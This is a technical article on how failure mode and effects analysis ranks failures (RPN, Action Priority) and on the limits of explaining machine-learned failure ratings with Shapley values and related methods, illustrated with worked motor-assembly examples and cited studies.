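# Explaining machine-learned failure rankings in safety-critical engineering

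## How engineers rank failures and what a model takes over

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or manufacturing process can fail, judge how serious each one is, and decide which to design out first. The US armed forces formalised it in 1949, and Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces its arrival in car making to Ford in the 1970s. The results go in a table, where each row describes one failure mode (a specific way a part or function can fail) along with its effect, its cause and a set of ratings. A table can run to hundreds of rows, more than a team has the time or money to act on, so the order of the rows largely determines which failures get attention.

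Teams of engineers have traditionally ranked failures by discussion and simple arithmetic. Machine-learning models can now predict the ratings used in the ranking or produce the ranking directly. An engineer who has to approve the result needs a way to find out what it is based on. What needs explaining depends on which parts of the manual procedure the model has taken over.

### From function to action

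The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general international standard for the method, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). According to the standard, the purpose is to work out how an item or process might fail to do its job, so that engineers can find a remedy. Car makers and their suppliers mostly follow a handbook that the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published together in 2019. The software company PTC lists the handbook's seven steps: planning and preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation.

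The team first breaks the product or process into elements and writes down what each one does. AIAG's (2020) corrections to the handbook recommend an action verb followed by a noun, such as "transports current". A failure mode is a way an element can fail to perform its function. Quality Digest explains that the effect appears one level up in the product and the cause lies one level down, an arrangement known as a failure chain. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a handbook example, the motor that raises a car window. The body that holds the motor's brushes bends (the cause), the switching system intermittently connects the wrong coils (the failure mode), and the motor turns too slowly and with too little torque (the effect).

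In the risk analysis, the team gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the cause arises, and detection is how likely the failure is to escape the checks in place, so a high detection rating is bad. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, reproduce criteria for manufacturing processes that they attribute to AIAG. A severity of 9 means that the failure may endanger a worker, with warning, and a 5 means that some of the product needs rework off the line. An occurrence of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.001% and a 6 to about 0.2%. A detection rating of 4 means that an automatic check after the operation finds the faulty part and locks it.

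Two invented rows, from a line that assembles small electric motors, show what happens next.

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Press leaves a spring clip half seated | Greasing device leaves a bearing short of grease |
| Effect | Clip may fly out at the next worker, with some warning | Some motors need rework off the line |
| Cause | Worn press tool | Blocked nozzle |
| Severity (S) | 9 | 5 |
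| Occurrence (O) | 3 | 6 |
| Detection (D) | 4 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 108 | 120 |
| Action Priority | Low | Medium |

The traditional way to order the rows is the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three ratings:

RPN = S × O × D

Row A scores 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 and row B scores 5 × 6 × 4 = 120, so B ranks first, although A is the one that can hurt somebody. That ranking could still be right. If the line builds a million motors a year, the occurrence ratings imply about ten half-seated clips and about two thousand dry bearings. Somebody has to weigh ten chances of an injury, most of which the automatic check should catch, against a large amount of rework. Multiplying the scores settles this trade-off without anyone having to say how many reworked motors are worth one injury. The scores also only indicate order, and multiplying such scores is one of several long-standing objections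 to the arithmetic. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* had already, by its fourth edition (2008), advised against using RPN as the primary means of assessing risk and against setting a threshold above which a team must act.

The 2019 handbook replaces the product with Action Priority, a lookup table that turns the three ratings into High, Medium or Low. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's help page, gives the full table. The user finds the band for severity, then the band for occurrence within it, then the band for detection. Row A falls in the bands 9–10, 2–3 and 2–4, which give Low. Row B falls in 4–6, 6–7 and 2–4, which give Medium. So B still comes first, even though the scheme's designers meant to put severity ahead of the other two ratings. In other cases, the table does favor severity. Barsalou compares a row with ratings of 10, 6 and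 2 to a row with ratings of 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first, a life-threatening failure, gets High, and the second, a barely noticeable one, gets Low.

*FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) describes what the handbook asks of the team at each priority level. For High, the team must either improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, it may improve the controls. The handbook also recommends that management review failures with a severity of 9 or 10, but only if their priority is High or Medium. Row A is Low, so the handbook requires no action and recommends no management review, even though the failure may injure a worker.

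The choice of rule can therefore change which failures a company acts on as well as how it ranks them. A company that acts on every RPN of 100 or more would act on both rows. One that acts only on High would act on neither, and one that acts on High and Medium would act on B alone. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings, of which 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100 and 3,199 had a High priority. Like row A, 625 of the combinations had a Low priority but an RPN of 100 or more. Ratings in a real FMEA are not spread evenly from 1 to 10, so the proportions would differ from plant to plant. Barsalou, like Panyukov and colleagues, adds that Action Priority ranks the need for action and does not measure the level of risk.

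After the team acts, it rates the row again. Better prevention lowers the occurrence rating, and better checks lower the detection rating. Severity usually stays the same unless the engineers change the design concept. If the team takes no action, the risk and the Action Priority don't change.

### Hazards at the level of the vehicle

FMEA starts from parts and functions. For vehicle electronics, engineers also carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which starts from what could happen to the whole vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), Part 3 of the functional safety standard ISO 26262, covers the concept phase of development, which includes HARA.

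In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues apply the procedure to two generic steering systems. One malfunction they consider is a sensor that measures the driver's steering torque in the opposite direction. The hazard is that the car moves sideways when it should not. Analysts judge each hazard in a range of operational situations by the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation, from E0 to E4) and the controllability (how well the people involved can avoid the harm). Together these determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least critical) to D (most critical). Hazardous events below A go into a category called quality management.

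HARA has no detection rating, and the FMEA table has no rating for controllability, which can depend on the people involved. Becker and colleagues distinguish a driver who is paying attention while the car steers itself from one who is not, because only the attentive driver can take over at once. They also ran an FMEA on the same steering systems, but left out estimates of how likely each failure was to occur and to be detected, because they had no specific design to assess. A model that supplied those numbers at the concept stage would have to take them from other designs.

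### Where a model enters

Younus and colleagues, who review the use of AI in FMEA, write that companies want help with it because the work takes a lot of expert time and brainstorming introduces participants' biases. Another reason is that teams write their tables in free text with inconsistent terms, which makes old tables hard to reuse. The amount of this work that a model takes over can vary.

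A model takes over the least when it only predicts ratings from failure records such as repair notes, warranty claims or breakdown logs. For row A, it reads the notes on loose clips and predicts 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection. The RPN formula or the Action Priority table then converts these ratings into a priority. An engineer can check each rating against the published criteria and, if the order looks odd, see which of the three is responsible. Testing is needed to show how often such models are off by a point, but a one-point error would matter here. If the model predicted an occurrence of 4 instead of 3, row A would have an RPN of 144, well ahead of B, and its Action Priority would go from Low to High.

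A model can also predict the priority directly. Its developers train it on past rows that carry a final label or position, and it returns "Medium" for B and "Low" for A without intermediate ratings. This removes the ratings, which an engineer would normally check for mistakes. If A comes out Low, the engineer can't tell from the output whether the model treated the injury as minor, the worn tool as rare or the automatic check as reliable. Agreement with past labels is also weak reassurance. Panyukov and colleagues count 62 Low cells among the 100 in the Action Priority table, so a model that gave every failure a Low priority would match most of the table.

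Engineers hand over the most when a language model writes the rows as well as rating them. From a description of the assembly line, it produces functions, failure modes, effects, causes and ratings. The most serious error may then be a missing row, because an unlisted failure mode has no rank and an engineer reading the finished table can check only the rows that are there. AIAG describes the visible result of an FMEA as a record of what a cross-functional team collectively knows, and treats the team's discussion of the design and its risks as the important part. A team that edits a machine's draft may still have that discussion, but the table is no longer evidence that it took place.

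### The four parts of a ranking's basis

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, the ranking depends on four things: the input facts, the ratings the model learned from, the relation it learned, and the rule that turns scores into an order. An engineer needs different information to check each one.

The input facts are whatever the model received about the row. To check them, an engineer needs the input values, their sources, and how much evidence supports them. For example, row A has an occurrence rating of 3. Suppose the line has built 20,000 motors without a loose clip. When an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.015%. That is compatible with a rating of 4, which would make the row High. The engineer would want to know the count, the period it covers, whether the same press was in use, and whether some operators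 had logged the fault under another name.

The model learned to reproduce the scores that teams gave to earlier rows, and those scores carry the teams' habits. Moghrani, Aoulmi and Attia (2023), in *Hybrid RPI-MCDM Approach for FMEA*, note that different teams can set different priorities for the same failures, and Maisano and colleagues object that the usual procedure does not record how much team members disagreed. The scale also changes. Danger to a worker with warning is rated 9 on the criteria that Maisano and colleagues reproduce, but the handbook as AIAG corrected it in June 2020 gives a 10 to any health or safety risk to a manufacturing or assembly worker. The corrected scale would raise row A's RPN to 120 and tie it with row B, even if nothing changed on the assembly line. An engineer would therefore need the earlier rows, the edition of the scale used for each, and the individual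 scores if anyone kept them. The engineer would also need to know whether each rating dates from before or after the team improved its controls, since many tables hold both.

The learned relation is how the model gets from its inputs to a rating or a priority. People who ask for an explanation usually mean this part, and it is the only part that the manual procedure does not put on paper. The engineer has to see which inputs affected the output, in which direction, and whether they would do so again on the next row. This requires either reading the calculation or changing the inputs and checking how the output changes. If someone deletes the words "towards operator" from the record for row A and the severity stays at 9, the model was relying on something else.

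The rule that turns scores into an order is the easiest part to inspect when it is separate from the model. The engineer needs the formula or table, any threshold, and the method for breaking ties. Ties are common, and when Moghrani and colleagues used three years of breakdown statistics to rate 20 failure modes of a conveyor belt at an Algerian phosphate mine, four pairs had the same RPN rank. When they gave the three ratings different weights, the order changed even though the ratings stayed the same. A model that predicts priority directly learns the rule as part of the relation between its inputs and the priority, so there is no separate formula to inspect.

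### What an explanation can settle

People who ask whether an automated ranking is trustworthy may be asking what the model used, whether that is a sound basis, or whether the resulting order is right. The order can be right even when the basis is unsound. Suppose the model gave row A its severity of 9 because the record came from the press station, where past teams had rated nearly every failure 8 or above. The model used the station's name, which is a poor basis because the rating would fall if the factory moved the same job, with the same danger, to another station. But a careful team would also have given the failure a 9, and the order is the same as it would have been by hand.

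Conversely, a model can use the right facts and predict all six ratings correctly, and the RPN will still rank the greasing fault above the clip. Whether that order is right depends on what the plant is willing to give up for fewer injuries, which inspecting the model can't reveal.

The three questions also need different evidence. Finding out what a model used requires examining the model or experimenting on it. Judging whether that is a sound basis for ranking requires knowledge of presses and clips. Checking whether the order is right requires an independent ranking or a record of what failed later. Later failures are imperfect evidence, because a team that fixes row A never finds out how many clips would have come loose.

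An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can read. An example is the pair of rules "if the record mentions danger to a worker, severity is 9; if it mentions only rework, severity is 5", which rates both A and B correctly. These rules are the whole calculation, so a reader can see exactly what the model used. The rules may still be poor. This pair would give a 9 to a record that reads "no danger to worker".

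A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after the model has run. For row B, it might be a note that attributes most of the occurrence rating of 6 to the number of blocked nozzles in last year's log. Many such notes are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the output. These shares are often Shapley values, which are calculated using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Because the note comes from a separate calculation, it can be wrong about how the model produced the rating.

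An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model used, and plausible if an expert finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For row A, the faithful explanation is "severity 9 because the record came from the press station". The explanation "severity 9 because a loose clip can strike a worker" is plausible but false for this model. An engineer who receives the plausible version will check it against what she knows about clips, find nothing wrong, and approve the rating. If she had received the faithful version, she would have found it absurd and sent the model back.

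## What mathematics shows about explaining a ranking

The RPN is a good test case for explanation methods because its formula, S × O × D, is public. An engineer can compare any explanation of the RPN with the formula, which she can't do for a model with thousands of learned parameters. A method that explains this product misleadingly is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. But engineers and statisticians disagree about whether the RPN means anything.

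### What the product of three ratings means

The three ratings are ordinal, so the steps between levels have no fixed size. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that addition makes sense only if the steps are equal, and that multiplication also needs a true zero. The ratings have neither property. In the occurrence criteria that Maisano and colleagues reproduce, a failure rated 4 is ten times as frequent as one rated 3, but a failure rated 10 is only twice as frequent as one rated 9. Row B's occurrence rating is twice row A's, but its failure rate is about 200 times as high.

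Since only the order of the levels carries information, a company could renumber them without changing its judgement about any failure. But renumbering can change the ranking. If the company kept severity levels 1 to 8 and renumbered the top two as 12 and 15, row A would score 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 and overtake row B's 120.

Multiplication also leaves large gaps between possible values. Wheeler counts only 120 different values among the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that 88% of the range is empty and that the four largest values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. The only possible value between 108 and 120 is 112, so row B's 12-point lead is two steps on the scale. Twenty-four combinations share the value 120: every arrangement of 4, 5 and 6, of 3, 5 and 8, of 3, 4 and 10, and of 2, 6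 and 10.

Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, ask whether ratings of 8, 1 and 1 describe the same risk as 2, 2 and 2, since both have an RPN of 8. Wheeler gives a more alarming example of two failures that each affect about one vehicle in three and score 360. One makes the vehicle dangerous without warning, though engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch at the design stage. Bowles makes the same objections in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) and judges the method seriously flawed.

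The critics' replacements give different answers for rows A and B.

| Rule | Row A | Row B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, S × O × D | 108 | 120 | B |
| Sum, S + O + D | 16 | 15 | A |
| Three-digit code, severity first | 934 | 564 | A |
| Lowest rating, with all three scales equally important | 3 | 4 | B |
| Lowest rating after allowing for importance (severity 10, occurrence 5, detection 1) | 6 | 5 | A |

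The IEC standard offers the sum as an alternative for ratings on a logarithmic scale, where adding ratings corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. Wheeler proposed the three-digit code, which sorts by severity, then occurrence, then detection, and needs no arithmetic. A reader of Wheeler's column objected that the code would put 811 above 799. Because no amount of frequency can make up for one step of severity, the code ranks a failure that almost never happens, and that the checks almost always catch, above a slightly milder one that is frequent and hard to detect.

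The last two rows of the table use Franceschini and Galetto's method, in which the team first rates the importance of each scale from 1 to 10. For each scale, the method takes the larger of the failure's rating and 11 minus the scale's importance. The smallest of the three results is the failure's priority. An unimportant scale therefore can't pull the priority down. Franceschini and Galetto tried the method on four cooling-fan failures with RPNs of 100, 50, 42 and 108. With the importances in the last row of the table, the failure with an RPN of 42 came first. The method avoids multiplying, but it assumes that a 7 for severity is comparable to a 7 for occurrence, and the team still has to choose the importances.

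Ciani and colleagues defend the RPN. They compared it with four alternatives on ten failure modes of a train's heating and air-conditioning system, using ratings from three reliability experts, and concluded that the ordinary RPN gave the most reasonable order. Adding the ratings produced ties, and a formula that raised severity to an exponent made it outweigh the other ratings. The conclusion was their own judgement, and they had no record of later failures to check it against. More usefully, every formula ranked the same failure first, an electrical fault in the evaporator blower.

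In *Risk Priority Number*, Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson (2014) repair the method instead of replacing it. They use it to decide which software defects in weapon systems to fix first, and convert the ordinal ratings to proportional ones before combining them. Their six levels become 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 24, so the worst level counts three times as much as the one below it. This answers the objection about arithmetic only if people can defend those ratios. Another of Wheeler's readers called the RPN an aid to engineering judgement and not a substitute for it. That is a fair defence of using the RPN as a rough screen when a few failures stand out under any sensible rule, but it doesn't help with rows A and B, which change places when the rule changes.

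### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose a plant uses the RPN anyway and an engineer wants to know why row B scored 120. A Shapley value is an input's contribution to the output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could change from a baseline to their actual values. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every group T of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. The term v(T) is the output when the inputs in T have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

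Take row A as the baseline and change its ratings to row B's one at a time. If severity changes first, from 9 to 5, the RPN falls from 108 to 60, and the change in occurrence then raises it from 60 to 120. If occurrence changes first, from 3 to 6, the RPN rises from 108 to 216, and the change in severity then lowers it to 120. Detection is 4 in both rows, so it contributes nothing at any point. The averages are:

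- severity: (−48 − 96) / 2 = −72
- occurrence: (60 + 108) / 2 = +84
- detection: 0

These add up to row B's lead of 12. An engineer can explain the result by saying that the greasing fault ranks higher because its more frequent cause slightly outweighs its milder effect.

The result changes with the baseline. If the baseline is an ideal failure, with all three ratings and the RPN at 1, Row B's remaining 119 points split into 40 for severity, 42.5 for occurrence and 36.5 for detection. Row A's remaining 107 points split into 44, 29 and 34, in the same order.

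| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row B against all ones | 40 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 119 |
| Row A against all ones | 44 | 29 | 34 | 107 |
| Difference between those two lines | −4 | +13.5 | +2.5 | 12 |
| Row B against row A | −72 | +84 | 0 | 12 |

Detection gets 34 points in row A and 36.5 in row B, even though its rating is 4 in both, because the RPN is a product of the ratings. With severity and occurrence at their actual values, raising detection from 1 to 4 adds 81 points to row A and 90 to row B.

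The top two lines of the table explain why each score is higher than 1, and only the bottom line explains why B ranks above the other row. An engineer who received the two separate explanations might reasonably subtract one from the other to find out why B came first. She would get the third line, which attributes 2.5 points of B's lead to detection and makes severity look almost unimportant. All the figures are correct Shapley values or differences between them, but they answer different questions. SHAP tools often use the average over many records as the baseline, so adding rows to the table can change the explanation of an existing row. An attribution is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

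### Explaining an order

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) analyzes the general difference between scores and orders. A ranking depends only on the sign of the margin between each pair of items, that is, on which score is larger. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore preserves the order. For example, squaring every RPN would change every attribution without changing any item's position.

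If the score is a weighted sum of inputs, the margin between items i and j splits exactly into one term per input:

margin = Σ w × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where w is the input's weight and xᵢ and xⱼ are its values for the two items. No baseline is necessary, and an input with the same value in both items contributes zero. Once inputs interact, the split depends on the path from one item to the other. Cheng proves that such a split is independent of the path exactly when the relevant mixed partial derivatives are zero, meaning that the effect of one input doesn't depend on the level of another. For the RPN, the mixed derivative for severity and occurrence is the detection rating, 4. This explains why severity cost row B 48 points when it changed first and 96 when it changed second. The gap of 48 is 4 times the four-point change in severity times the three-point change in occurrence. The Shapley formula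 deals with the ambiguity by averaging over the paths, which is a convention, though a reasonable one.

Taking logarithms avoids this path dependence for the RPN, because it turns the product into a sum while preserving the order. In Ciani and colleagues' railway case, the logarithmic RPN was the only alternative that kept the original ranking. On the logarithmic scale, row B's margin over row A is ln(5/9) + ln(6/3) + ln(4/4), or about −0.59 + 0.69 + 0, and this split is exact. A company that ranks by RPN could print the three terms for any two neighbouring rows without a machine-learning tool.

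A learned model rarely has such a convenient form, and several groups have built attribution methods for comparisons. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses the outcomes of contests between pairs, such as sports matches, to explain why one item beats another. This would suit a team that finds it easier to say which of two failures is worse than to put a number on each. Maisano and colleagues, for instance, ask each expert to rank the failures on each scale.

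*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) proposes Pairwise Shapley values, which compare an item with one chosen for its similarity. Its house-price example compares a home with a similar one, much as an appraiser would. In an FMEA, a useful comparison might be the last failure that the budget covers, since the owner of a failure ranked just below it will want to know why theirs was excluded.

A table of 300 rows has 44,850 pairs, so anyone summarizing them has to choose which pairs count. Cheng leaves that choice to the user, who might give more weight to the top of the list. *RankingSHAP* (2024) attributes the order of a whole list at once and notes how little work exists on explaining either pairs or lists. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, found that existing attribution methods for search rankings often correlate weakly or contradict one another. They propose axioms that any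 such method should satisfy and a version of the Shapley value for rankings. In their user study, the results matched people's intuitions, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful. All this work comes from other fields, and failure tables have far fewer items and much coarser scores than search rankings.

### Models trained on the ratings themselves

Wiangkham and Vongvit (2026) applied SHAP directly to FMEA tables in *Integrating Machine Learning with FMEA for failure prioritization and process risk analysis*. Using 50 failure modes from two processes in light-bulb manufacturing, they trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict each failure's RPN from its severity, occurrence and detection ratings. The model reached an R² of 0.985 with a mean absolute percentage error of 2.84%. Severity ranked first in the SHAP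 analysis, followed by occurrence and detection. They conclude that the framework is transparent and improves prioritisation.

But the RPN is the product of those three inputs, so multiplying them gives it exactly. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the model approximates a multiplication. The approximation could also change the ranking. Two failures with RPNs of 108 and 112 differ by less than 4%, so errors that average nearly 3% could reverse their order.

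The formula treats the three ratings identically, so if SHAP ranks severity first, the reason must lie in the ratings of those 50 failures or in the model's errors. An input whose values vary a lot from row to row usually gets a large share of the SHAP importance. In a plant where every failure could injure somebody and every severity rating was 9, severity would get a SHAP importance of zero, and a manager would be wrong to conclude that severity doesn't matter there.

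This kind of explanation also cannot reveal a wrong rating. If the team had mistakenly given row A a severity of 5 instead of 9, its RPN would be 60. A good model would predict about 60, and SHAP would divide the 60 correctly. The explanation covers only the rule that turns scores into an order, which was already written down. The same would be true of a model trained to reproduce Action Priority from the three ratings.

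SHAP could be informative if the model predicted a different target. If a model learned to predict from the ratings which failures management paid to fix, the attributions might show that managers respond to severity and ignore detection. If it predicted severity from repair notes, the attributions might show which words the model relied on. In both cases, the engineer would have no formula to check the attributions against.

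### Limits on attributions for learned models

Several mathematical results limit what attributions can reveal in those cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values have both properties. The paper shows that such methods can give exactly the same attribution to models with opposite local behaviour, provided the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the record in question and another way elsewhere.

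For example, suppose two models predict the occurrence rating for blocked nozzles from a single input, the number of hours between cleanings. For a line that cleans every 40 hours, both predict 6, and both have an average prediction of 4 over past records. Because there is only one input, completeness forces both attributions to be +2. But the first model predicts 5 for a 30-hour interval and 7 for a 50-hour interval, while the second predicts 7 for 30 hours and 5 for 50. If an engineer reads "+2 for cleaning interval" and orders cleaning every 30 hours, the predicted rating will fall under the first model and rise under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test using only the attribution can do no better than guessing which model she has.

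There are two good replies. First, developers can build a model whose prediction can only rise as the interval gets longer, which rules out the second model and removes the ambiguity about direction. Second, an engineer with access to the model can enter 30 hours and see what it predicts. Bilodeau and colleagues observe that an attribution is only a summary, so some pair of different models will always have the same attribution. Their result is a reason not to use attributions for questions that a direct query would answer.

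Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from rule-based explanations, which are sets of input values that fix the prediction whatever the other inputs are. A set is irreducible if removing any one of its values breaks that guarantee. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a non-zero share, give a relevant one zero, and rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this misranking can occur in boolean functions (those with only true-or-false inputs and outputs) with any number of variables.

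A small invented model of the press in row A has all these faults. It predicts an occurrence rating from whether the tool is new and whether the crew services it weekly:

| | Serviced weekly | Not serviced weekly |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | 4 | 4 |
| Old tool | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a press has a new tool and weekly service, and all four combinations of tool and service are equally common. The prediction is 4, and the new tool alone guarantees it, so service is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. The average prediction is 4.5, so the Shapley values must add up to −0.5. Learning that the tool is new lowers the expected prediction from 4.5 to 4 if the engineer learns this first, but raises it from 3.5 to 4 if the engineer already knows that service is weekly. These two changes cancel, so the Shapley value is 0 for the tool and −0.5 for the service.

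A defender of the Shapley value would say that this is a correct answer to a different question. It describes how each fact moves the expected prediction away from the average, and for this press, learning about the tool lowers the expected prediction as often as it raises it. The dispute is about how an engineer will use the answer. If she wants to know whether the predicted rating would stay the same if servicing were cut, the sufficient set shows that it would, while the attribution suggests that only servicing matters. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that such misreadings challenge the use of these measures in high-stakes fields.

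The proofs establish that such functions exist, but not how often they arise among the models that companies train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves a better understanding of that to future research. Huang and Marques-Silva also propose a measure of importance that respects relevance, which they expect to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees.

Inputs that tend to vary together cause further problems. The Shapley formula requires outputs for mixtures of actual and baseline values, and some mixtures may not describe anything real. This is harmless for ratings, because any severity can go with any occurrence, but replacing half the details in row A's repair notes with row B's could produce a note about a spring clip that is short of grease. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian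 and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values introduces new complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem about ranking a model's inputs by importance, not about ranking failures. It applies when inputs are correlated and the model is retrained. Suppose a model predicts row B's occurrence rating from the number of blocked nozzles last year and the hours the crew spent clearing them. These two inputs carry nearly the same information, so the trained model may rely mainly on either one, depending on the random seed. Two equally accurate models can then rank the inputs in opposite orders. This possibility, which statisticians call the Rashomon property, is the theorem's main premise.

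An engineer can't have a ranking of inputs that is faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete, which for Caraker and colleagues means that it contains no ties. If one model relies more on blockages and a retrained one relies more on hours, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it can't be stable. Only a tie between the two inputs could avoid this conflict, and completeness rules out ties. The computer proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

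The effect can be large. For an idealised version of gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two equally informative inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input gets about five times as much credit as the other. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them, which they regard as a conservative estimate.

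Their result still allows an engineer to get a faithful ranking for one fixed model, since they accept that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. The problem arises when a company retrains its model after every FMEA update and reads the attributions as facts about the production line. In that case, they recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging the SHAP values, which in their analysis brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Interchangeable inputs then come out as ties. For row B, a tie would mean that the records can't separate the blockages from the hours spent clearing them.

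## Tests of models that predict failure ratings

Before asking why a model gave a failure a severity of 9, an engineer will want to know how often the model's ratings are right. Developers usually test this by withholding some of the rows that people have rated, training the model on the rest, and comparing its predictions for the withheld rows with the human ratings. The resulting score depends on which rows they withhold, what they count as a match, and how good the human ratings are.

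### Scoring a model against past ratings

Sader, Husti and Daróczi (2020), in *Enhancing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Using Auto Machine Learning*, ran an early test of this kind at a Hungarian farm machinery factory. They used a year of claims about the feeder house, which carries crops from the cutting head into a combine harvester. The log held 1,532 failures, such as under-tightened screws. Each claim had 23 inputs, including written descriptions of the fault and its repair, damage codes and costs. Quality engineers checked and re-rated the claims, and the researchers trained one model for each rating with Google AutoML, which selects and tunes models automatically. The company scores severity and occurrence from 1 to 10, but it replaces detection with "impact", which covers repair effort and damage to the company's reputation. Impact is scored from 1 to 3, so the highest possible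 RPN is 300.

About a tenth of the claims went into the test set. Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the test claims that the model rated correctly. These differ because AutoML counted a prediction only if the model gave it a score of at least 0.5. For severity, 103 of the 141 test claims passed that threshold and 96 of those predictions were correct. Precision was therefore 96/103, or 93.2%, and recall was 96/141, or 68.1%. The F1 score combines the two:

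F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It came to 0.787 for severity, 0.765 for occurrence and 0.892 for impact.

The 93.2% leaves out 38 claims on which the model was unsure. The factory would have to rate those by hand or accept the model's best guess. Sader and colleagues also report how often the best guess was right at each level. Weighted by how common each level is, those figures average about 76% for severity, 78% for occurrence and 89% for impact. A model that gave every claim an impact of 1 would get 58% of the impact ratings right. If errors in the three ratings were independent, all three would be right for about 53% of claims.

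The direction of the errors also matters. Sader and colleagues accept a rating that is one step too high, because it only moves the failure up the list. But the model underrated a third of the test claims that the engineers had given a severity of 7, rating them 5 or 3. This figure is rough, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine claims.

Sader and colleagues dropped the highest severity levels (8 to 10) and occurrence levels (7 to 10) because AutoML needs at least 50 examples of each level. This removed only two claims from the severity data and 61 from the occurrence data, but it limited the models' RPNs to a maximum of 7 × 6 × 3 = 126. The company starts its full problem-solving procedure above 160, so no claim could trigger it, however dangerous the fault. The researchers acknowledge that their models predict too few high RPNs and attribute this to a lack of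 data. They also report an average RPN error of only 3.86 points, but they calculated it over the whole dataset, most of which they had used to train the models.

One input was an initial assessment of how critical the claim was, so the models' ratings may partly reflect a judgement somebody had already made. Other inputs recorded the time and cost of the repair, which nobody knows until the repair is finished. The test is therefore evidence that a model can help sort incoming complaints, which is a different task from rating failures that have not happened yet, as an FMEA for a new design requires.

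Ten-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. Developers split the rows into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. *Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) used it to test a model for a submersible pump, which made 90.09% of classifications correctly, compared with 77.47% for an earlier model. But if a factory logs the same loose screw forty times, random splitting, whether done once or ten times, puts some of those records in the training data and others in the test set, so the model can score well just by recognising the screw. Testing on the following year's claims would be harder and closer to how a factory would use the model.

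Even that would only show that the model reproduces the judgement of the people who rated the claims. Suppose the team at the motor plant in the earlier example always set occurrence one point too low. A model that copied the team perfectly would have 100% precision and recall, but every occurrence rating would be wrong.

### How far human raters agree

Hospitals borrowed FMEA from engineering, and researchers have tested whether two hospital teams get the same result. Two teams at one English hospital trust separately analysed how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each team found about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518, and the teams disagreed on the five most important failures. A model trained on either team's table would have learned priorities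 that the other team did not share.

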